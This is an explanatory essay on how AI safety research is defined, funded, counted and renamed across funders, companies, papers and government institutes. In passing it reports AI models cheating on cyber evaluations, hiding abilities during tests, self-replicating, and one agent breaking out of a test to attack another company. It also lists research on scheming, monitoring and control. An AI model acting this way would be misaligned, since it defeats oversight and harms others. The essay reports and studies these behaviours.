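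Suppose a team wants to make a coding agent perform equally well when users reword their requests. Whether this counts as fundable safety research depends on the funder. The answers below are based on each funder's published rules.

| Funder | Would the project qualify? | Rule on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Probably, unless a company would pay for it | Excluded making AI more capable |
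| NSF, 2023–24 | Yes, if the team defined a safety property and could test it | Excluded safety gained mainly through better standard performance |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Probably not, since the failures are honest mistakes | No general exclusion |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Only if it reduced a danger to collective security | None among the first-stage criteria |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Perhaps, as basic research but not as product engineering | Excluded general capability tests with no link to safety |

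If everyone started calling robustness work simply "AI research", this team would lose some possible funders but not all of them. NSF and Schmidt Sciences could keep the same rules under any title. The money is protected by a sentence in the call for proposals saying what the funder won't pay for, and funders have written such sentences into calls with several different names.

### How much money goes to safety

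There is no agreed total for safety funding. 80,000 Hours put 2020 spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at around $50 million. Open Philanthropy's 2025 funding call and the Alignment Project alone total about $76 million, at $1.35 to the pound.

The two programmes together equal between 0.015% and 0.04% of Habryka's estimate of total AI investment in 2023. The comparison is rough, because the years differ and much of the investment presumably paid for chips and buildings. It also leaves out safety research inside AI companies, for which outsiders rarely see a budget.

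The total depends heavily on whether it includes robustness and reliability. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If each costs the company $500,000 a year (an invented but not extravagant figure), their work costs $75 million a year, about as much as the two grant programmes together. Counting these engineers as safety staff would roughly double the total, but Open Philanthropy's distinction would exclude most of them, since much of their work would presumably be on ordinary faults and outside attackers.

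Neither way of counting safety spending is wrong, but a charity asking donors for money has a reason to prefer the narrow definition, which makes safety look neglected, while a company answering its critics may favor the broad one, which includes the engineers who keep its service running. An estimate of "safety funding" is therefore close to useless without a definition, and a ratio of safety to capability spending is worse, because reliability work can be counted on either side.

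### OpenAI's separate teams

OpenAI made the best-known promise to a separate safety team. In July 2023 it set up Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years.

The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so the team's share would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power rose tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the total.

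Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it anything near 20%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team and told Bloomberg that it was integrating the members more deeply into its research to help achieve its safety goals.

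OpenAI's explanation applies the argument for a single field to one company, where people who work on safety should work alongside the people who build the models. Leike's account suggests a different cause, that the company's priorities had shifted towards products. Both could be true. But if the reports about computing power are accurate, the team was short of resources while it was still separate, so merging it can't have caused the shortage.

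The two leaders drew different lessons about whether safety work should have a separate team. Leike joined Anthropic and led another alignment team. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which announced that it would approach safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems for the same engineers.

OpenAI continued to create and dissolve specialist groups. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for artificial general intelligence, and that he wanted to work on policy more independently. In February 2026 OpenAI broke up its small Mission Alignment team, created less than 18 months earlier. It made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist, reassigned the other members, and called the change a routine reorganisation.

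OpenAI continued to work on safety after these events. It kept a group called Safety Systems, whose head explained in September 2026 why the company wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2024, it gave a board committee the power to delay a release over safety concerns. The dissolved teams had mostly studied future systems or advised on policy, while Safety Systems deals with models that OpenAI is about to sell. This fits the view that commercial pressure leads companies to work on reliability now and neglect problems that customers haven't met yet. But three teams at one company are too few to establish that, and founders leaving or personal disputes could explain much of what happened.

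### Moving product engineers to reliability

In August 2026, Anthropic moved ordinary product engineers onto work that many people would call safety, rather than dispersing specialists across the rest of the company. This shows that a company can use the safety label and have a well-known alignment team, yet still treat reliability and security as a job for its other staff.

It also shows how quickly a company can staff work that doesn't require a specialist background. Product engineers already know how to limit an agent's permissions or find out why a service fails one night in fifty, and management can reassign 150 of them with one decision. Hiring 150 researchers who can tell whether a model has learnt the wrong goal would take far longer. Counting robustness as normal engineering makes the pool of possible staff for such engineering work much larger.

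But a company can reverse such a decision just as quickly. Product engineers lent to reliability work may go back to products when the pressure eases. The head count alone doesn't show how long they will stay, what they have finished, or whether the move made Anthropic's systems safer.

Governments have hired specialists into separate bodies. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute probably could not have assembled such a group without a distinct remit of some kind, though its name now uses the word "security". Earmarked money can also be temporary. In March 2026 the institute expected the Alignment Project to reopen for applications that summer, but by August it thought a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it still planned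 other academic grants.

### Advice to people choosing a job

Careers advisers have to apply the distinction to individual jobs. In 2022, 80,000 Hours published anonymous answers from experts on whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capability. Some thought such a job could provide useful skills and influence inside an important company, while others worried that it would speed up dangerous technology and that people would find it easy to rationalise staying.

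The organisation became stricter about its job board listings after the departures from OpenAI. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, wrote in July 2024 that he had lost confidence in the company's commitment to safety. He still listed OpenAI vacancies, but only in information security and direct safety work, which were a small share of the jobs the company advertised. He explained that a listing wasn't an endorsement of the employer.

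That policy only works if people can tell safety jobs from other jobs, and outsiders may have to rely mainly on the title. An engineer on a reliability team might spend the week making a coding agent finish more tasks, which is capability work by most standards. Another, on a product team, might build the control that stops the agent from accessing live customer data. If employers dropped the label, an adviser would have to ask what each person would do in the job, which would be slower but probably more accurate.

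Graduates also use the label to find one another and to decide what to study, which may matter more in a new field than in an old one. Open Philanthropy reports that many researchers have moved into safety research in recent years and produced useful work, but it can't know how many would have done the same work if it had been called robust machine learning. The word "safety" surely attracts some people who want to prevent harm and puts off others who associate it with fears about superintelligence. I know of no study that has counted either group.

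### Two predictions

People who want to keep the label predict that without it, dedicated money and posts would be absorbed into general budgets. For example, a hypothetical programme might be able to fund ten of 100 proposals, 20 of which are about robustness. If reviewers have no preference between topics, two robustness projects will win on average. If they favour higher benchmark scores, perhaps none will. Reserving three grants for robustness would guarantee funding for three such projects regardless of reviewers' preferences.

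People who want to drop the label predict that everyone else will treat safety as somebody else's job. The same example shows how this could affect funding. Suppose robustness becomes popular enough that five projects would win grants on merit. If reviewers think the three reserved grants already cover the subject, they may fund no others, and robustness would get two fewer grants than it would have won without the reservation.

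The grant programmes' records only moderately support the first prediction. Every funder described here found it necessary to say what it would pay for that ordinary research budgets might not, and two had far more applicants than they could support. But NSF's programme and the Alignment Project each had a distinct name and budget, and neither is taking applications now, so a name can help a funder set money aside without ensuring that the funding is renewed.

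Evidence for the second prediction comes mainly from Leike, who complained about the culture of a whole company while it had a prominent safety team. One would expect this if colleagues had left safety to the specialists, but also if managers were in a hurry to release products, an explanation that doesn't depend on the label. Anthropic's transfer of product engineers counts somewhat against the prediction, since the company already had specialists and still gave the work to other people.

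Because OpenAI had promised a specific number to a named group, Leike and reporters could also compare that number with what Superalignment received. If the company had promised only to make safety part of everybody's research, nobody outside could have shown that it fell short. A company that merges its safety staff into other teams could preserve this check by publishing how much computing power and staff time it spends on agreed kinds of safety work, and by keeping the definitions fixed from year to year.

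## How papers and research agendas get sorted

Researchers have no agreed rule for which work counts as safety research. Anyone who writes a research agenda, surveys experts, counts papers or publishes a company's safety spending has to choose one, and the choice changes the result. Safety research made up about 8% of the papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026 under one rule, and little more than 1% under another.

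### Where robustness and reliability belong

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues counted robustness to distributional shift as one of five safety problems. Leech and colleagues divide the subject differently in their review of ten problems that AI2050, a programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, wants researchers to solve by 2050. They treat making systems more capable, assuring their performance, and aligning their goals with people's as three separate problems, and they put robustness under assuring performance.

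Leech and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that ordinary AI research will take care of robustness. They say the field judges papers mainly on best-case performance, sometimes ignoring robustness, and that authors don't normally report how much their results depend on the random numbers used in training. Reviewers could change these habits without creating a separate field, but until they do, researchers who work on robustness may find it harder to publish.

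*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) has a longer list, which sorts technical work on "AI reliability and security" into 105 areas and 20 categories. Its robustness category covers jailbreaks, tampering with training data, small changes to inputs, and ways to control a model that its developers don't trust. Many people would call the last of these alignment research. Reliability is in the survey's title but has no category of its own.

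People who count safety papers need similar lists. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and found eight types of risk. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which works with analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, trained a program to find safety research among all English-language AI articles in a large database. The LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper that three leading machine-learning conferences have accepted since 2019.

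| List | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | One of five safety problems | No separate entry |
| Leech and colleagues | Part of assuring performance, separate from alignment | Discussed as a limit on current capabilities |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Three of eight types of risk: noise, attacks and changing conditions | No separate type |
| O'Brien and colleagues | One of 20 categories | In the title only |
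| ETO | Counts as safety | Counts as safety if the work concerns real-world use |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Resistance to attacks counts as safety | Belongs to a separate class, with truthfulness and explainability |

Suppose a researcher writes a paper on why a coding agent fixes a bug one night and fails to fix it the next. ETO would probably count this as safety research, because it defines the field as work on making systems perform their intended functions in real conditions with few harmful side effects. In the conference count, the same paper would probably fall under reliability.

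ETO's definition is close to Russell's idea of good AI, but ETO distinguishes safety from general progress. It excludes papers that only make AI systems more accurate or efficient, even though accuracy helps robustness. It also normally excludes research agendas, so even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might not count as safety research.

### What 53 experts considered promising

Several overviews, including the Singapore Consensus of 2025, describe the field's research areas. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to rank these areas, so they invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written important papers in them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the researchers (about 10%) responded.

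Respondents chose categories they knew about and rated each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance rating was how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability rating was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions.

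| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
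| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| 65 | Resisting small hostile changes to inputs | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |
| 75 | How training algorithms favour some solutions over others | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Respondents preferred tests and monitoring to theory. Classic work on adversarial robustness ranked near the bottom, though only four people rated it. This suggests that even researchers who count it as safety may not consider it the best use of safety money.

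The ranking at the top is just as fragile. Forecasting new abilities was the survey's highest-ranked safety topic, but only three people rated its importance, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. One respondent also worried that such forecasting could help people develop dual-use capabilities, which might cancel out its safety benefits. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to check for this kind of side effect.

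The formula also affects the ranking. Restricting access to a model and hardening its interfaces scored 4.75 for importance, joint third on the list, but only 2.75 for tractability, so it came 44th overall. A government with $1 billion to spend should probably give more weight to this area's importance than to what $10 million could achieve in two years.

Respondents disagreed most about building AI systems designed so that engineers can verify them, which is close to what Russell wants. That area ranked 45th, and its 12 ratings were spread widely between high and low. They agreed much more about monitoring agents and uncovering hidden abilities. This may be because a new test is easier to picture than a new kind of AI, but respondents weren't asked to explain their scores.

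The ranking omits five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models, such as robots. All 24 areas in those categories received too few ratings to be included. Most respondents never rated these areas, so their absence doesn't mean that the experts considered them unimportant. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that privacy and fairness may be underrepresented because their sample included many machine-learning academics.

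The survey's definition of severe harm could also have put these areas at a disadvantage. If a hiring system wrongly rejected 100,000 applicants and each lost $20,000, the total loss would be $2 billion, a fifth of the survey's threshold for severe harm. A funder who cares about such harms should treat the missing categories as missing data rather than as a low score.

### How the count changes with the rule

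Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023. A paper qualified if its title, abstract or keywords mentioned AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term related to designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system. The search returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and following the citations.

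They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't cite a clear need for safe AI as their motive, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 of the 2,783 papers, about 14%. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. The papers that discussed existential risk directly were in this smallest group.

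Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is much broader than work on existential risk. They argue that a narrow definition could exclude people who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and lead people who doubt the existential risk to oppose safety measures in general.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search was likely to find a broad field. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, while databases of peer-reviewed papers miss much of the work on existential risk, which often appears in preprints and on forums such as LessWrong. They acknowledge this gap in the databases. Their review still disproves the idea that AI safety research has to be about existential risk, but it can't show how much of the research is about that risk.

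ETO's totals are far larger because it uses a deliberately broad definition and searches many more articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2% of AI research.

These totals measure growth only roughly. The later table in ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles overall. The previous edition counted 45,000 articles, and its 30% American share comes to 13,500. The number of American articles therefore seems to have fallen between the two editions, even though the later table shows American output growing by 66% over its six years. A change in the database or in how ETO identifies articles is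 a more likely explanation than a real decline.

The conference count uses a narrower definition but gives a higher share. A language model classified 2,328 of 55,794 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

The overall share of safety papers at the conferences is higher than ETO's 2% mostly because it includes the rapid growth since 2024. From 2019 to 2023, the conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or about 0.9%. That is less than half of ETO's share for nearly the same years, as expected with a narrower definition.

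The total depends on which topics count as safety. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers, and adversarial robustness for 298. Excluding both as ordinary machine learning would leave 1,373 papers, or 2.5%. Only nine papers are about controlling models that might be working against their developers, although that area came 15th in the expert survey. Conference counts miss workshop papers and reports, so they may understate newer areas like this one.

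Some of the growth may also come from a change in vocabulary. A program that reads abstracts can't distinguish a team that has taken up a new problem from one that has started to describe its old work as safety. Either would raise the share, but only the first would mean that more people were working on safety.

### Who does safety research

Defining the field by its people avoids arguments about topics. The conference count checked papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links for about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers it could check, and for 150 of 954 in 2026. Those 150 are the little more than 1% of accepted papers mentioned earlier, though the true figure is somewhat higher because the search missed some links.

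Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had links to specialist organisations, compared with 16% of those from 2026. Most of the recent growth has therefore come from people outside those organisations. This is encouraging for anyone who wants safety to become a normal part of AI research, but it doesn't show that the specialists are no longer needed. They may have introduced problems that others later took up, which a count of papers wouldn't show.

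*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship among people who publish on AI safety and AI ethics. Two authors are linked if they have written a paper together, and more closely linked if they have written several. The study uses co-authorship rather than citations because people who write a paper together have to engage fully with each other's work, whereas a citation may be only a passing mention.

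The study leaves out everyone with only one paper in the dataset, which removes about 78% of the authors and leaves 4,564. The network would otherwise be too sparse to analyse, but this also excludes any fairness researcher whose only paper in the dataset was written with a safety team. Such people may be important links between the two communities.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe relations between the communities as divisive and sometimes unhealthy. They cite several works that treat the link with existential risk as a defining feature of AI safety, including research by Ahmed and colleagues on the field's "epistemic community", the people who together decide what counts as knowledge in it. They also cite the linguist Emily Bender as questioning whether the AI safety community contributes anything distinctive. A researcher who agrees with Bender may not want to be in the field, even if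 it is defined inclusively.

### Four projects and four rules

Suppose four teams apply for the same safety grant:

- A doctoral student trains an image classifier on deliberately altered pictures because she is curious about how neural networks see.
- A hospital team adjusts a diagnostic model so that it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. They want doctors to know when to distrust it.
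- A software company studies the inside of a language model so that its engineers can improve its products faster.
- A group of alignment researchers trains a chatbot from human feedback, hoping to learn how to make AI do what people want.

The funder could use any of four rules. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would accept projects whose teams aim to prevent or reduce harm. ETO would sort projects mainly by topic. Hendrycks and Mazeika would check whether the work improves the balance between safety and capability. Ren and colleagues would check whether the team's chosen measure of safety already rises with capability. If it does, the rest of the field will probably improve it anyway.

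| Project | Motive | Topic | Balance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of an image classifier | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration of a medical model | Yes | Probably | Yes | Depends on the formula |
| Interpretability of a language model | No | Yes | Unclear | No score to compare |
| Training from human feedback | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

The student fails only the test of motive. Her method should make the classifier harder to fool without making it much better at recognising ordinary pictures. Ren and colleagues found that resistance to altered pixels didn't rise with capability, so greater capability alone is unlikely to solve her problem. She could pass the test of motive by adding a paragraph about self-driving cars to her application, without changing her experiments.

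The hospital team does well under most rules. Its work improves the balance because adjusting a model's stated confidence needn't make its diagnoses more accurate. But one common measure of calibration closely follows capability and another barely does, so the team could pass or fail depending on which it chose. ETO's list of topics doesn't name calibration, though its general definition would cover misplaced confidence in a diagnosis. The conference count would probably exclude the project as reliability research.

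The company's interpretability project is hard to classify because understanding a model doesn't change any of its scores. The engineers might use what they learn to remove a dangerous behavior or to build a stronger model sooner. Critch's argument that the effect of technical work depends on its users applies here, and neither measurement rule can classify the project in advance.

The alignment researchers have the right motive and topic, but they probably fail Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, because this kind of training can also raise capability. If the team measures success by which answers users prefer, it probably fails the correlation test too, since more capable models already tend to score higher. If it measures resistance to jailbreaks instead, the project passes. The result under the correlation rule therefore depends more on the test a team chooses than on the work it does.

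These rules suit different jobs. Sorting by topic is practical for classifying 50,000 papers, but it includes work that companies would pay for anyway. Motive matters in hiring, because a researcher's aims affect what she does when a project changes direction. The other two rules need results, so a funder can't apply them with much confidence before the work begins. The funder could choose applicants partly by topic and require the teams it funds to publish how their work affects both safety and capability.

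### Who benefits from a wide or a narrow definition

Researchers on fairness and present harms have the most to gain from a wide definition of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count research on bias, misinformation, surveillance, concentration of power, and training on artists' work without their consent as AI safety. They say the field often treats these topics as marginal, and they want the people who study them to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

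Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also want an inclusive field, and expect it to attract more funding and support. But they present AI safety as a continuation of older work on the safety of technology, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it is a mistake to treat it as a branch of safety engineering. The two arguments for a wide definition can therefore lead to different fields, one built around engineering methods and the other around any research that aims to reduce harm.

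Even a wide definition of AI safety leaves out related research. ETO includes work on detecting bias in a hiring system but excludes philosophical work on what fairness requires, although the engineer who builds the detector has to assume some answer to that question. It also excludes most research on protecting privacy. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* defines the field as research on "unintended behavior", which excludes research on surveillance systems that harm people as their owners intended.

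Whether verification specialists belong to the field depends on the definition. ETO includes verification when it concerns systems in real use, while the conference count has no separate heading for it among its 17 kinds of safety research. A narrow definition probably harms these specialists less than fairness researchers, because they can also publish and find work in software engineering.

People who study less-studied dangers may prefer a narrow definition of AI safety. Suppose a funder divides $10 million among the areas in the conference count in proportion to their papers. Interpretability would get about $2.8 million, and scheming and deception, with 34 papers, would get about $146,000. If a wider definition doubled the total number of papers without adding any on scheming and deception, that area's share would fall to about $73,000. Funders don't have to divide money this way, but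 a small subject is easier to overlook in a larger field.

A narrow definition can be just as unfair to people who study AI systems in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that a recent classification by Delaney and colleagues covers only technical safety research done before deployment. That would leave out much of the work that Leveson's followers consider essential, such as finding out whether a programmer has time to read the changes she approves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* adds that outside researchers who want access to monitoring data from deployed systems will probably need legal protection. Calling their work safety research might help them get a grant, but it wouldn't make a company share its records.

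## What happened where the word safety was replaced

Since early 2025 the British and American governments have both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and the hosts of the international AI summits have dropped it from the summits' titles. These changes are the nearest thing to a test of what dropping the word would do, but they are poor tests because a lot else changed at the same time. Neither government gave Russell's reason for dropping it, which is that safety belongs inside ordinary AI research.

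### The UK institute

The British institute had already changed its name twice, from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce and then, in November 2023, to the AI Safety Institute, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. It was to study misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

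On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said in the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute would gain a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

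Both statements can be true only if bias had been a small part of the work. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, likewise described its original aims as dealing with AI-made weapons and the possible loss of control over a superintelligence.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also kept loss of control within the institute's remit, citing a warning in the International AI Safety Report that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from misuse.

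Critics disagreed about what the government had given up. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. He said it was unclear whether anybody still planned to address harms such as bias. Heidy Khlaaf (2025), by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned instead that superficial checks carried out in the name of security could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name.

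The Transformer newsletter *The AI Security era has begun* interpreted the UK institute's new name as a refocus on catastrophic risks. It argued that combining those risks with AI ethics had made progress on safety harder, because politicians who disliked one part would reject the whole package. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh instead expect a broad definition to win more support. The newsletter also suggested that the British government was mainly trying to please Donald Trump, who had just returned to office. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* notes that the announcement followed a speech in Paris by US vice-president JD Vance criticising AI safety efforts.

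### What the UK institute did next

The institute changed its website immediately. Politico, as quoted by Transformer, reported that it had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removed references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare.

The research changed much less. The best evidence is UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, because its measurements began before the renaming and continued after it. In late 2023 the best models completed under 5% of the institute's hour-long software tasks, and by 2025 they completed over 40%. The report also covers simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. These are standard topics for people worried about loss of control, and a body interested only in criminals and hostile states would have less reason to study them.

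The institute's director gave a similar account in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), which reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, built a test for early signs of self-replication, and tried ways of detecting models that hide their abilities during testing. The institute's 2026 publications support this account, though a director has reason to describe the year favourably. In April the UK AI Security Institute published work on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and on how the wording of a question affects sycophancy. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

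Ministers also kept these risks in the official remit. In a House of Lords answer, *AI Security Institute*, Lloyd (2025) listed "risks from autonomous systems" alongside cyber-attacks and criminal misuse.

The institute has also grown. Eight months after it began as a taskforce, UK AISI had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It now has more than 100 technical staff. It planned much of that growth under the old name, so the change of name explains little of it.

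Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* (September 2026) puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and says the government granted it £240 million in 2025. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced another £120 million, nearly two years' spending at £66 million a year. The government's budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

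The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the new funding with that year's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those incidents would have alarmed ministers whatever the institute was called, so the funding doesn't show that the word "security" attracts money where "safety" didn't. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also still used the old word, saying that a new AI Biosecurity Lab, part of the same package, would ensure that Britain leads the world in "AI safety and security".

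The bias work is harder to follow because Kyle had assigned it to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which a new government under Andy Burnham disbanded in July 2026. Tracing it further would mean looking in the successor department. Computer Weekly reports that members of the House of Lords asked for assurances about the AI Security Institute during the reorganisation.

### The US institute

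The American institute dated from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and was part of NIST, the government's standards agency. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's job as defining the risks of AI and advising people on how to reduce them. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

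Lutnick's reasons were openly political. CIO Dive quotes him complaining that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The headline of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The office stayed inside NIST, which presented it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025).

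CAISI's evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CAISI would also investigate foreign influence through AI systems made by America's adversaries. "Demonstrable" may be the most important word in the announcement because, read strictly, it excludes dangers that nobody has yet observed, which are the subject of much alignment research. But a risk can become demonstrable later. In June 2025, an agent that broke out of its test and attacked another company was mostly a thought experiment. After the attack on Hugging Face, it was an ordinary cybersecurity risk.

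Americans disagreed about the change much as the British had. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Both wrote within about a month of the announcement, so they were interpreting Lutnick's intentions rather than CAISI's work.

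Mint puts the annual budget of CAISI, the American office, at $10 million. The British institute spends about nine times as much, at $1.35 to the pound. CAISI's small budget limits what it can test, but a comparison of the two countries in 2026 doesn't show whether the renaming led to a cut.

The idea of using another name predated the Trump administration's decision. Axios (2025) reports that a House committee had approved a bipartisan bill the year before, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a centre with a new name. "Reliability" would have been an odd replacement, because a centre that took the word literally would have had no reason to check whether a reliable model also helps people make weapons.

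The British institute provides a better test than the American one of how a new name affects an institute, because the same party was in power before and after the change. In the United States, a new administration with a different view of regulation changed the institute's name and remit together, so nobody can separate their effects.

### From Bletchley to Paris and India

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the first summit, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's account, they spent the first day on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI and part of the second on international cooperation. South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits.

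A year later, UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* still called the upcoming Paris meeting the "Third AI Safety Summit". France held it in February 2025 as the AI Action Summit, and India followed with the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

The summit's agenda had changed along with its title. France used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of AI investment, and the European Union promised €200 billion. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't address "harder questions" about national security. It was therefore criticizing the summit as too soft on serious risks in the same week that it renamed its own institute. Transformer called the summit an embarrassing failure.

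Some of the safety work continued outside the meetings. Several companies published safety frameworks shortly before Paris because they had promised to at the previous summit, in Seoul. The International AI Safety Report, an independent review of the science launched by the British government, changed its title slightly but kept its subject and the word "safety". The international network of government institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Shortly before the Indian summit, it published a note on where its members agreed and disagreed about testing AI systems.

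Technical bodies can agree on how to measure whether a model copies itself, but only heads of government can promise to act on the result. The new summit titles probably contributed little to the decline in attention to safety. France and India, as hosts, wanted investment and wider use of AI, and American policy had reversed between Bletchley and Paris.

### Safety advocates who dislike the word

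Some of the people most worried about AI have also wanted to drop the label, for reasons unlike Russell's. The best-known statement of their case is *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who posts as So8res. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.) Soares argued that "safety" names only part of the goal. He wants AI to make the long-term future go as well as possible, which requires more than not killing everyone. The word also suggests that researchers could succeed by building a harmless system that does nothing useful, or that nobody should ever take a risk.

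Soares's own standard for "safe" is very low. He would accept an AGI whose deployment had no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, provided it was powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous one. He compares this to a computer circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which engineers can usually improve a great deal. One way to improve such a circuit is to run it many times and take the majority answer, which for 10,001 independent runs is right about 98% of the time, but nobody can do that with an event that kills a billion people. Soares is arguing about design, though, and thinks that anyone able to get a powerful system below 50% would already have solved most of the alignment problem and could go on to make the danger much smaller.

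Russell would drop the label because he thinks safety should be part of ordinary AI research. Soares thinks that research is going badly, and he supports researchers who do less capability work and publish less of it. Soares could therefore stop using the word "safety" and still want a separate field.

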